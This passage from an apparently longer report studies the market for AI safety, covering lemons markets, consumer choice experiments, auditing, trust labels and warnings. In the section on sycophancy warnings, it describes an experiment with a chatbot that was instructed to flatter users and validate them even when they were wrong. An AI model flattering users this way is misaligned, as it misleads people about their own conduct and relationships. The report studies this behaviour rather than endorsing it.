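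Akerlof's customers cannot judge a particular product, but they know the average quality. Buyers of used cars can learn it because bad cars break down. Buyers of a credence good may get no such evidence, so their estimate can stay wrong for years. Suppose the customers in the example believe that 90% of chatbots are careful ones when only half are. They will pay up to $94, which is $24 more than the average product is worth. Both makers stay in business, so the market looks healthy, but the careful maker still gains $55 a month per customer by turning careless. Misplaced confidence lets bad products sell at a good product's price, as it does with imaginary goods, although suspicion can also harm a market by driving good products out.

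Good sellers can respond by publishing proof of their quality. Suppose that four makers have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and that anyone can verify a published score. If none of them publishes, customers assume the average of 60, so the maker with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 50 for the other three, which leads the maker with 70 to publish, followed by the maker with 50. Customers can now infer that the last maker has the lowest score. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei and colleagues point out that in practice it often stops halfway, because sellers choose which figures to publish or hide bad news in complicated documents. With AI safety, it is doubtful that unravelling would even start, because customers cannot easily verify a published score of 90.

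### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues built a small market of this kind to see how people behave when some AI systems are lemons. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: deciding whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins (£0.10) for each correct answer. After every decision they learned whether the answer was right and saw ten new systems, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

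Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. They also varied what participants could see:

- No disclosure: only the names of the systems.
- Partial disclosure: each system's accuracy in earlier tests. Every good system had a high figure, but so did a third of the lemons.
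- Full disclosure: the accuracy figure and the quality of the training data, which together identified the lemons with certainty. Only one group, with nine lemons, had this information.

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Whether delegating improves on this depends on the accuracy of the available systems. The table shows the accuracy implied by the study's design for someone who picks a system at random, and for someone who picks at random among systems with a high accuracy figure. The last column shows the share of decisions that participants actually delegated, with the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined.

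| Lemons among the ten | Accuracy with no disclosure | Accuracy with partial disclosure | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

People delegated less when lemons were more common, but they didn't adjust nearly enough. An average participant should have delegated every time with three lemons, and with nine lemons only when full disclosure revealed the good system. Participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates did not become significantly more accurate over the 30 rounds.

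Partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they used the accuracy figures to avoid lemons. They earned about 36 more coins in each set of ten decisions than the groups that saw only names when there were three lemons, and about 24 more when there were six. That is roughly one extra correct answer in ten. With nine lemons, the gain was eight coins and not statistically significant.

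Full disclosure raised delegation to 57.7% in a market where nine out of ten systems were lemons, and participants earned about 91 coins more per set than those who saw only names. They still made over 40% of the decisions themselves, although they could identify a system on the screen that was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but their experiment could not separate these explanations. The full-disclosure group had only 30 participants.

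The result for partial disclosure is encouraging, because real buyers will probably never have more than partial information. But it depended on conditions that AI buyers seldom have. The accuracy figures were always true, and a low figure always meant a lemon. The price was fixed and sellers made no decisions, so the experiment tested how buyers choose in a lemons market but not whether good sellers leave it.

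"Quality" here meant accuracy, and participants saw the result of each decision at once, so the systems were closer to experience goods than to credence goods. Safety should be harder to learn about. The lemons failed 85% of the time, and participants still misjudged how common they were after 30 rounds of feedback. Users of a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations have far less to learn from. Erlei and colleagues warn that if lemons were systems with poor safety, users might underestimate the risks even under full disclosure.

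### What people say they would choose

Sellers will spend money on a hidden quality only if someone is willing to reward it. Researchers have tried to measure the demand for safety with choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary at random. Respondents have to give up one feature to get another, so researchers can estimate from their choices how much they value each one.

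Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems. Each system came with four of eleven ethical principles, and each participant made 11 choices about medical, financial or educational AI. Safety appeared under the heading of non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. It came fifth, after privacy, fairness, transparency and trust, with a weight of 0.144 against 0.226 for privacy and zero for solidarity, the baseline. In their model the probability of choosing one system over another is

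1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the total weights of the two systems. If one system offered non-maleficence where the other offered solidarity, and they were otherwise the same, about 54% of people would choose the safer one. Safety weighed about twice as much in the medical setting as it did on average.

The average combines people with very different preferences. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their choices. For the 8% they call safety conscious, non-maleficence had a weight of 2.08, which implies that 89% of them would choose the safer system in the same comparison. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call this group ethically disengaged and suggest that its members leave such matters to institutions. That may be right, but someone who clicked at random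 to finish the survey would also show no clear preference.

No option had a price, so the study cannot show what anyone would pay. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately described a system as "designed to be fair in operation" rather than as fair, to avoid suggesting that the systems had motives of their own. Participants were therefore choosing between claims about what the systems were designed to do, which the maker of a useless safeguard could also make.

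Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, did include prices. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, or neither, that differed in monthly price and in three ways of handling conversations. Dividing the weight of a feature by the weight of a dollar gives its value in money:

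| Promise | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in the answers | $6.46 |
| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value respondents placed on keeping human readers out rose to $15.24. These sums are large for a subscription, but they come from hypothetical choices. Zou also left out "neither" answers, so the estimates apply only to people who would take one of the plans. Only 18% of respondents said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

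The promises in Zou's study are also about privacy, which overlaps with safety but does not include whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. They do resemble safety promises in one respect, because a subscriber cannot see whether an employee has read her conversations. In the survey the promise was true by assumption. A real customer has to discount it. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will keep its word, a promise worth $11.20 when kept is worth

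0.6 × $11.20 = $6.72

An honest company would then receive only 60% of the promise's value, and a dishonest one would receive the same amount for nothing.

Customers also often don't know facts they could look up. Over 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing was associated with a larger difference in tool use than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This correlation may arise because cautious people both read policies and use the tools.

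People give safety more weight when they are choosing rules for everyone. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. The proposals also differed in who would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

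The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the preference was not statistically significant. They were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, so supporting regulation is evidently different from wanting it to put safety before innovation. Carroll and colleagues also found that non-maleficence weighed least in China (0.04) and most in Australia (0.36).

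These respondents did not have to pay for a safer product, and they could consistently support strict rules and still buy the cheapest chatbot. A customer who pays extra for safety cannot tell whether she has received it, and much of the benefit may go to strangers. A rule, by contrast, binds every maker, and she can hope that an inspector will check what she cannot. The three studies provide evidence of demand for safety as a stated purpose, for privacy promises and for public rules, but none observed anyone paying for a measured reduction in harm.

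### When profit rewards safety

A maker can also have reason to invest in safety when customers ignore it, because accidents are expensive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this incentive in an AI supply chain. One provider sells several competing firms access to a language model. The firms might be travel agencies that want a chatbot. The language model lowers their costs, but its accidents damage their reputations or lead to fines. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for extra safety training.

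More training helps, but with diminishing returns. In a simplified version of the model, a firm whose chatbot has had n examples of safety training loses D/n to accidents, where D measures how badly accidents hurt its profit. Each example costs c. The firm therefore chooses n to minimise

D/n + cn

Setting the derivative to zero gives n = √(D/c). If D is $1,000,000 and an example costs $1, the firm pays for 1,000 examples, and accidents then cost it another $1,000. If the provider's own training is already worth 600 examples to the firm, the firm adds only 400.

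Tsoy finds that competition generally makes firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but for the industry the gain is partly a transfer between members. Competition can also have the opposite effect, because it reduces profits and therefore the total amount that firms find it worthwhile to invest.

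The provider may invest too little in training because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of what the training is worth to the firms. Suppose that extra training would cost the provider $600 and save ten firms $100 each. The provider and the firms would be $400 better off in total. But if bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it receives only $500 and does not do the training. Together, the firms would gladly pay more, but each negotiates separately.

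The incentive depends on the firm paying for its accidents. In Tsoy's model, customers' demand does not depend on safety, so an accident that nobody notices or traces to the firm costs it nothing. The incentive therefore weakens as safety becomes harder to check. Suppose that people trace only one in four accidents to the firm in the example. D falls to $250,000, and the firm pays for 500 examples instead of 1,000. The accidents then cause $2,000 of harm instead of $1,000, and most of it falls on other people.

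Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, whose frequency falls predictably as training data grows. There are good reasons not to extend its results to disasters. A firm has no accident costs to learn from if the event has never happened, and it cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The company's own expected loss is at most $100,000, or 1% of that harm.

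In Tsoy's model, regulators can increase investment in safety by raising fines or setting a minimum level of safety, although a very strict standard can make firms give up the language model or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with an audit that reliably detects whether a company meets the standard.

### Audits, and who checks the auditor

A good audit would let buyers look up a quality they cannot observe. An expert examines the product on behalf of many customers and publishes a verdict, which turns a credence quality into something close to a search quality. This has worked for simpler products. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to prefer the better ones. Public report cards in health care also had an unwelcome effect, giving providers a reason to select their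 patients by risk. Most of the evidence comes from experience goods, which are easier to regulate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for the companies that build the most capable AI. Outsiders would verify the companies' claims about safety and security, using confidential information such as the inner workings of models, training records and interviews with staff. Auditors would examine the whole company, not just its products, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. A verdict could become misleading within days or weeks, so each one would state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when they are no longer met.

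The proposal distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline and want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon, where auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. A buyer who reads that a company has "passed an audit" therefore needs to know which level of assurance the audit provided.

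The buyer also needs to know whether the auditor did the work well, which is another credence quality. A lax audit and a strict one can produce the same certificate. The lax one is cheaper and less likely to find problems, so a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer it.

Websites paid the American company TRUSTe for a seal meant to assure visitors of their good privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using a large dataset on which websites sent spam or spread unwanted software. He reported that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A privacy seal doesn't quite cover spam and unwanted software, but a visitor who took it as a sign of general honesty would have been badly misled.

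Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A seal that is easy to get attracts the sites that most need to look honest. Suppose that a seal costs $5,000. A well-known shop would gain only $3,000 of extra business from it, since customers trust the shop already, but a dishonest site would gain $12,000. If the certifier checks nothing, only the dishonest site buys a seal. Now suppose that the certifier keeps the fee but detects and refuses 70% of dishonest applicants. The dishonest site's expected gain falls to

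0.3 × $12,000 = $3,600

which is less than the fee, so it no longer applies. Once visitors learn that the seal means something, it also becomes worth more to honest shops. Edelman's comparison with a rival seal fits this account. BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and the sites it certified were slightly better than average, though not significantly so.

TRUSTe's customers could not easily see how little checking it did. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that between 2006 and 2013 the company had failed in more than 1,000 cases to carry out the yearly checks it promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors to a certified site during those years could not tell whether anyone had checked it recently. The seal could reassure them even when it was unwarranted, so whether people respond to labels on AI products is a separate question from whether those labels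 are warranted.

Brundage and colleagues make several recommendations that address these weaknesses. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving to or from the industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Governments could demand audits from companies that sell to them. This would weaken the selection effect Edelman described, because careful and careless companies would both need an audit to compete for the same contracts.

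Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The public would still have to trust this overseer, but it could judge audits more easily than a customer could, because it could compare many of them, repeat some at random and investigate after an accident.

An overseer could also measure an auditor's skill directly by planting weaknesses in a test system. If the auditor found 15 out of 20, its detection rate for weaknesses of that kind would be about 75%. Buyers could compare auditors by these rates, which are much easier to check than the safety of an AI model. The method is limited because an overseer can plant only the kinds of weakness it already knows about.

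## How labels, certificates and warnings affect trust and behaviour

Most customers will never read an audit. They see only its result, as a seal on a website or a line in an advertisement. How much more they should trust the product depends on how easily an unsafe product could have got the same seal.

### When a label carries information

In economics, a signal is a visible action that reveals a hidden quality. It works only if the action costs more for sellers who lack the quality. In the lemons example, customers would pay $60 a month more for the careful maker's chatbot if they could recognise it, so a convincing label would be worth up to that much to either maker. Suppose the label requires a demanding test. The careful maker can pass it for $10 per customer, but the careless maker would have to repair its product first, at a cost of $70. Only the careful maker gets the label, so customers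 can rely on it. If the label is a logo that anyone can display for $5, both makers buy it and customers still can't tell which chatbot is the careful maker's.

Real certificates usually fall somewhere in between. If s is the share of safe products that carry a label and u is the share of unsafe products that carry it, then

odds that a labelled product is safe = odds beforehand × s/u

Suppose a customer thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the label is on 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones, she should be 75% confident that a labelled product is safe. If it is on 90% of both, she should stay at 50%. Similarly, a notice about possible mistakes may remind people to check a chatbot's answers, but it cannot help them pick the safer chatbot if every chatbot carries it.

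Customers rarely know s or u. Know Center (2026), an Austrian organisation that awards a seal for trustworthy AI, calls trust a "key competitive factor". If that is right, the seal will also attract careless companies, much as TRUSTe's attracted dishonest sites, and its worth depends on how many of them the certifier rejects. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note that AI companies may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, which is easier when outsiders have limited access.

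### Trust, intention and reliance

A traveller might rate a chatbot's trustworthiness eight out of ten, say she would use it for visa advice, and still ring the embassy before she books. Her rating is reported trust, her statement is an intention to use, and the phone call shows how far she relies on the chatbot. A label could change any of these without changing the others. Scharowski, in a dissertation at the University of Basel, stresses the difference between trust and behavioural measures of reliance.

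Reliance is more directly linked to harm than trust or intention, but it is also harder to measure. Most experiments on AI labels ask people to imagine a system and fill in a questionnaire, so they provide much more evidence about trust and intention than about reliance.

### Experiments on trust labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging result, from a survey of 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning or music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. Then they learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment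 of users, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

| Rating (0 to 100) | Before the label | Increase with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but the study had no control group that gave a second rating without a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. After these questions, participants could easily have guessed that their second rating was supposed to be higher.

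Participants may also have read more into the label than it contained. Only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews with 12 people, some worried that the label could lead to "blind trust" because it did not cover how accurate the AI was. Only two of the 12 had understood the "fair user interaction" criterion as its designers meant it.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found a different result in a preregistered online experiment. Seals generally had no effect on how much participants trusted an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This would make sense if people judge a seal by who awards it, although people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, even though they understood seals for it least well.

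Other studies suggest that the certifier matters. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, found that a certificate's effect on how job applicants saw an AI interview depended heavily on whether they trusted the certificate. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom used or built AI at work, and found that the credibility of the labelling authority strongly influenced their trust. The interviewees disagreed about whether makers should be allowed to certify themselves.

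The wording of a label seems to matter less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read a text in which experts set out guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then read three stories that used the same word to describe AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. General trust, intention to use the AI, and confidence in driving with it were about the same in both groups. The "trustworthy" group rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, although the researchers had predicted that it would seem less benevolent.

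These two differences are weak evidence because the study made 13 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the wording had no effect, two or more would still be statistically significant about 14% of the time. Everyone in the experiment saw one of the two words, so the experiment cannot show whether either word is better than no label.

### The robo-advisor experiment

A robo-advisor is a program that chooses investments for a customer. In Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, the researchers tested whether people respond to an exceptionally strong form of assurance. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property for every possible input. For a robo-advisor f, the property might be

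for every customer x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

The formula means that every customer who wants to avoid risk gets a low-risk portfolio. A specialised program either proves this or finds a customer for whom it is false. A proof covers every customer, while ordinary tests cover only those the testers thought of. But the proof covers only the property in the formula. If the formula counts any portfolio of government bonds as low-risk, the proof will not protect anyone from a crash in bond prices.

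A proof is also a very good signal in principle, because a robo-advisor without the property cannot get one. Tausch and colleagues expected verification to be hard to misuse because it is expensive. The proof itself is hard to misuse, but customers who cannot follow it see only the word "proven", which any seller can print.

The experiment ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and that an online bank had assigned them an advisor. There were four versions:

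- No assurance: participants read that the advisor was an algorithm called FinBot, which the bank had used since 2022.
- Certified: they also read that the TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. This meant that it met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but not that it worked correctly.
- Verified: they read instead that FinBot's correct functioning had a mathematical proof, so it would reliably deliver the results it was supposed to. This did not mean that it met standards for its processes.
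- Human: the advisor was a trained banker called Holger Müller, with a certificate similar to the TÜV's.

After a simulated interview about their finances, participants saw a portfolio of bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. They could hand over any part of the inheritance, and the rest would go into an account that lost value through inflation. They then answered questions about the advisor.

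| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither kind of assurance raised trust in FinBot. People with the verified version invested €4,346 more on average than those with no assurance, and their median investment was €15,000 higher. Tausch and colleagues see this as a hint that assurance might affect behaviour without people noticing. The evidence is thin, because investment did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot. Individual investments varied so much that the 95% interval for the difference in means runs from roughly −€3,000 to +€12,000. The difference in medians is also weak evidence, because many participants chose round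 sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, and when answers cluster like this, a few people can change the median a lot.

The one clear effect of verification was that participants were more convinced they knew how the FinBot advisor worked, what it was for and where its limits lay. Their average rating was 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 without assurance. They had learned that a proof existed, but very little about how FinBot chose investments. A seal that makes people feel better informed than they are could discourage them from asking questions.

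The money was imaginary, and the researchers plan a new version with real incentives. Participants did respond to other information, though. At the end, half of them read that the advisor had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read about gains trusted the advisor more by 1.25 standard deviations, a far larger effect than the mathematical proof had, even though the text explained that market conditions were partly responsible for the results.

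Tausch and colleagues also expected a loss to damage trust more when the advisor had a certificate or a proof, but found no clear evidence of this. The vendor OwnYourAI, summarising another experiment, reports that trust fell more sharply when a certified AI turned out to be unreliable. This evidence is second-hand, but a label could plausibly raise expectations that a bad product then disappoints.

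### The trust tipping point

One proposed explanation for these conflicting results is a tipping point in trust, an idea that Adam and colleagues introduced in 2020 for seals on websites. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a label raises trust in a product that people do not yet trust much, but has no effect once trust passes a certain level. In Fischer and colleagues' description, however, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at both extremes.

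The Swiss results offer a rough test. The label raised trust by 9.1 points from a starting point of 49.4 and by 6.6 points from 66.7. The smaller increase might suggest that a tipping point was near, but there was also less room left on the scale. As a share of the distance to 100, the increases are

9.1 / (100 − 49.4) ≈ 18% and 6.6 / (100 − 66.7) ≈ 20%

On this measure, the label worked about equally well at both levels, so there is no sign of a tipping point below 67.

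FinBot started in the same range, with a trust rating of 3.16 without assurance, or 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. If a label works at 49 and at 67, a tipping point cannot explain why it failed at 54. A small sample alone does not explain the null result either. The 95% interval for the effect of certification on trust runs from about −0.31 to +0.11 points on the five-point scale. An increase like the one in the Swiss high-stakes ratings would be about 0.36 points, well outside this interval.

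The comparison is rough, since the studies used different questions and AI systems, and averages may hide tipping points in individual participants. But the studies' designs offer a simpler explanation. Scharowski and colleagues showed the same people an AI without a label and then with one, which drew attention to the label. Tausch and colleagues compared separate groups and warned participants that certification did not guarantee correct results. Few real seals carry this warning. A better test of the tipping point would randomly vary both the label and how trustworthy the system appeared without it.

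### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Trust labels are supposed to raise confidence in good products, while warnings are supposed to make people more careful with products that might mislead them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Earlier research had found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair their conflicts with others.

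The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Participants saw one of four versions of the screen:

- no warning
- a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a banner stating that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning about agreement, with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

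Simply telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure, although recent legislative proposals have focused on this kind of disclosure. The two more specific warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's wish to use it again. The largest effect, on whether the chatbot seemed morally trustworthy, was 0.18 standard deviations. At that size, about 57% of people who saw no warning rated the chatbot as more morally trustworthy than the average person who saw the warning did.

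None of the warnings had a significant effect on whether participants thought they had been in the right, or on whether they wanted to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence.

The results don't rule out an effect on influence as firmly as the title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. With the longest warning, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. A fall of 0.20 would exceed the researchers' threshold and be as large as any of the effects on trust. The evidence against an effect is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, where the interval for the longest warning excludes an improvement of more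 than 0.09. The longest warning therefore probably does little to make people apologise, but it might make them slightly less sure they were in the right.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why flattery might still influence people after a warning. The warnings did not change how understood and cared for participants felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. People also tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves. A warning may even give users a false sense of understanding the system, which earlier studies have linked to greater reliance on AI advice.

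The researchers worry that warnings could offer a "false sense of protection". Users in this experiment became slightly more suspicious, so that false sense is more likely to arise among the companies and legislators who put the banner there. They can see that the banner is on every screen, but not whether it changes what users do, such as apologising to a friend.

### A disclaimer on health advice

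General disclaimers may have even less effect. In October 2023, researchers in Germany asked 508 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. All of them read a conversation on the subject between a user and a chatbot, and half also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count. All three ratings were much more strongly related to participants' general attitude to chatbots than to the notice. Over half of participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's sources, so many had probably not taken in the notice. Excluding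 them did not change the results much.

A stronger effect might not have been better. The chatbot's information about sunscreen was correct, so readers who doubted it because of the notice would have ended up with less accurate beliefs. To judge whether a warning works, researchers need to test it on both correct and incorrect answers and see whether it helps people tell them apart.

### Labels on AI-made images

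In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether each post's claim was true (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026). Half of the claims were true and half were false. Within each half, six posts had an image made by AI and six had one made by a person. One group saw no labels, another saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

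The labels helped with the posts that lawmakers worry about most, which are false claims with AI images. Participants had an 84.9% probability of recognising these claims as false with a label and 82.1% without. But participants in the labelled groups were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it described only how the image was made.

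Overall, participants became slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that a person believes, F is the share of false claims that she believes, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the level of caution that participants showed, this is roughly the difference between believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and believing 40% and 25%. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but lawmakers hoped for a gain.

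Whether such labels do more good than harm outside the experiment depends on which images accompany false claims. The labels will flag many of these claims if most come with AI images, but if most come with real photographs from some other event, a missing label may make them more convincing. Participants relied on labels even when the labels were wrong, so a platform that labels carelessly can lead people to believe false claims and doubt true ones.

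### Labels with nothing behind them

The products in the trust-label experiments did not exist, so nobody had checked them. The Swiss participants rated short descriptions of AI systems. FinBot was fictional, and the TÜV's AI laboratory was not yet certifying AI systems when the experiment took place. These studies therefore measure the effect of the label alone. At best, a label adds a few points to reported trust, and in a comparison with a proper control group it had no measurable effect. Neither study provides good evidence that a label makes people hand over more money or drop a precaution.

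It was reasonable for the Swiss participants to trust the labelled AI more. Anyone who thinks a competent auditor has examined a product has reason to trust it more, by an amount that depends on s/u. But an unearned label can create the same belief, and then the extra trust has no basis. In Menger's terms, an unchecked seal is an imaginary good for a customer who wants evidence of safety, even if the product happens to be safe.

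An unchecked label may still do some good if it makes a specific promise. Companies have a reason to keep such a promise because a regulator can punish them for breaking it, as happened when TRUSTe skipped the yearly checks it had promised. Someone could test and enforce "Cautious customers get low-risk portfolios", but "Trustworthy AI" is too vague for that. Even a specific promise gives a company little incentive if nobody can discover that it was broken.

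Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers may make better use of formal verification than ordinary customers do. A bank that wants a robo-advisor can ask exactly which formula was proven and have its own experts check the proof. If the product has a certificate, the bank can ask how many applicants the certifier refused last year and why. If the certifier has never refused anyone, either only good products apply or it passes everything, and the bank should find out which before it pays extra for certification.

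## How users judge a chatbot's safety from its visible behaviour

A bank can question a certifier, but most customers can judge a chatbot only by how it behaves. They can ask it a few awkward questions and decide from its replies whether it seems safe.

### An experiment in looking for problems

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to test whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair replies. Using a tool the researchers had built, participants could talk to the chatbot about anything and flag any reply that troubled them. Together they held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects close to their everyday use of chatbots.

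Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after looking for problems than before, whether or not they had found any. Ratings could rise quickly even among people who started out sceptical. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

People who found no problems were understandably reassured, and those who did find some may have been reassured because they had expected worse. Someone braced for open racism who gets a slightly one-sided answer about taxes has found a problem, but also has some reason to think better of the chatbot. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants judged trustworthiness largely by the chatbot's performance and usefulness. A reply can be fluent and useful but still unfair.

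When people rate a chatbot higher after looking for problems, the rise might come simply from using it. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 Americans and found that frequent users saw chatbots as fairer, more trustworthy and less risky than infrequent users did. But people who trust chatbots probably use them more, so trust might explain the use rather than result from it. To isolate the effect of looking for problems, researchers would have to compare people who do so with people who spend the same time on ordinary tasks.

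People who give their first rating just after hearing that they will look for problems may rate lower than usual, and part of the later rise would then be a return to normal. A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation, because people asked to find faults would more naturally lower their second rating.

A rating of trustworthiness also leaves out much of what makes a system safe. For the 2025 survey, the team wrote questions about the perceived risk of discrimination, offensive language, and unhelpful or false answers. They deliberately excluded malicious use and other harms that a person cannot observe in her own conversations. Respondents thought the remaining risks were unlikely, though they rated false or unhelpful answers as the most likely of them. A user can therefore hold a favourable and fairly accurate view of everything she has seen without knowing whether the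 chatbot would help a stranger make a poison. *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, by the same team (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues), reports a shortage of validated scales for perceptions of AI. Researchers tend to adapt old questionnaires or write new ones, so "trustworthiness" may mean different things in different experiments.

Because trusting users flag fewer problems, the number of complaints a company receives depends partly on how wary its users are. If wary users report 20% of the problems they meet and trusting users report 5%, a company with equal numbers of each learns of 12.5% of problems. If the product then becomes popular and only a fifth of users are wary, it learns of 8%. Complaints per problem have fallen by more than a third, and the company could easily mistake this for an improvement in the chatbot.

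### What two conversations can reveal

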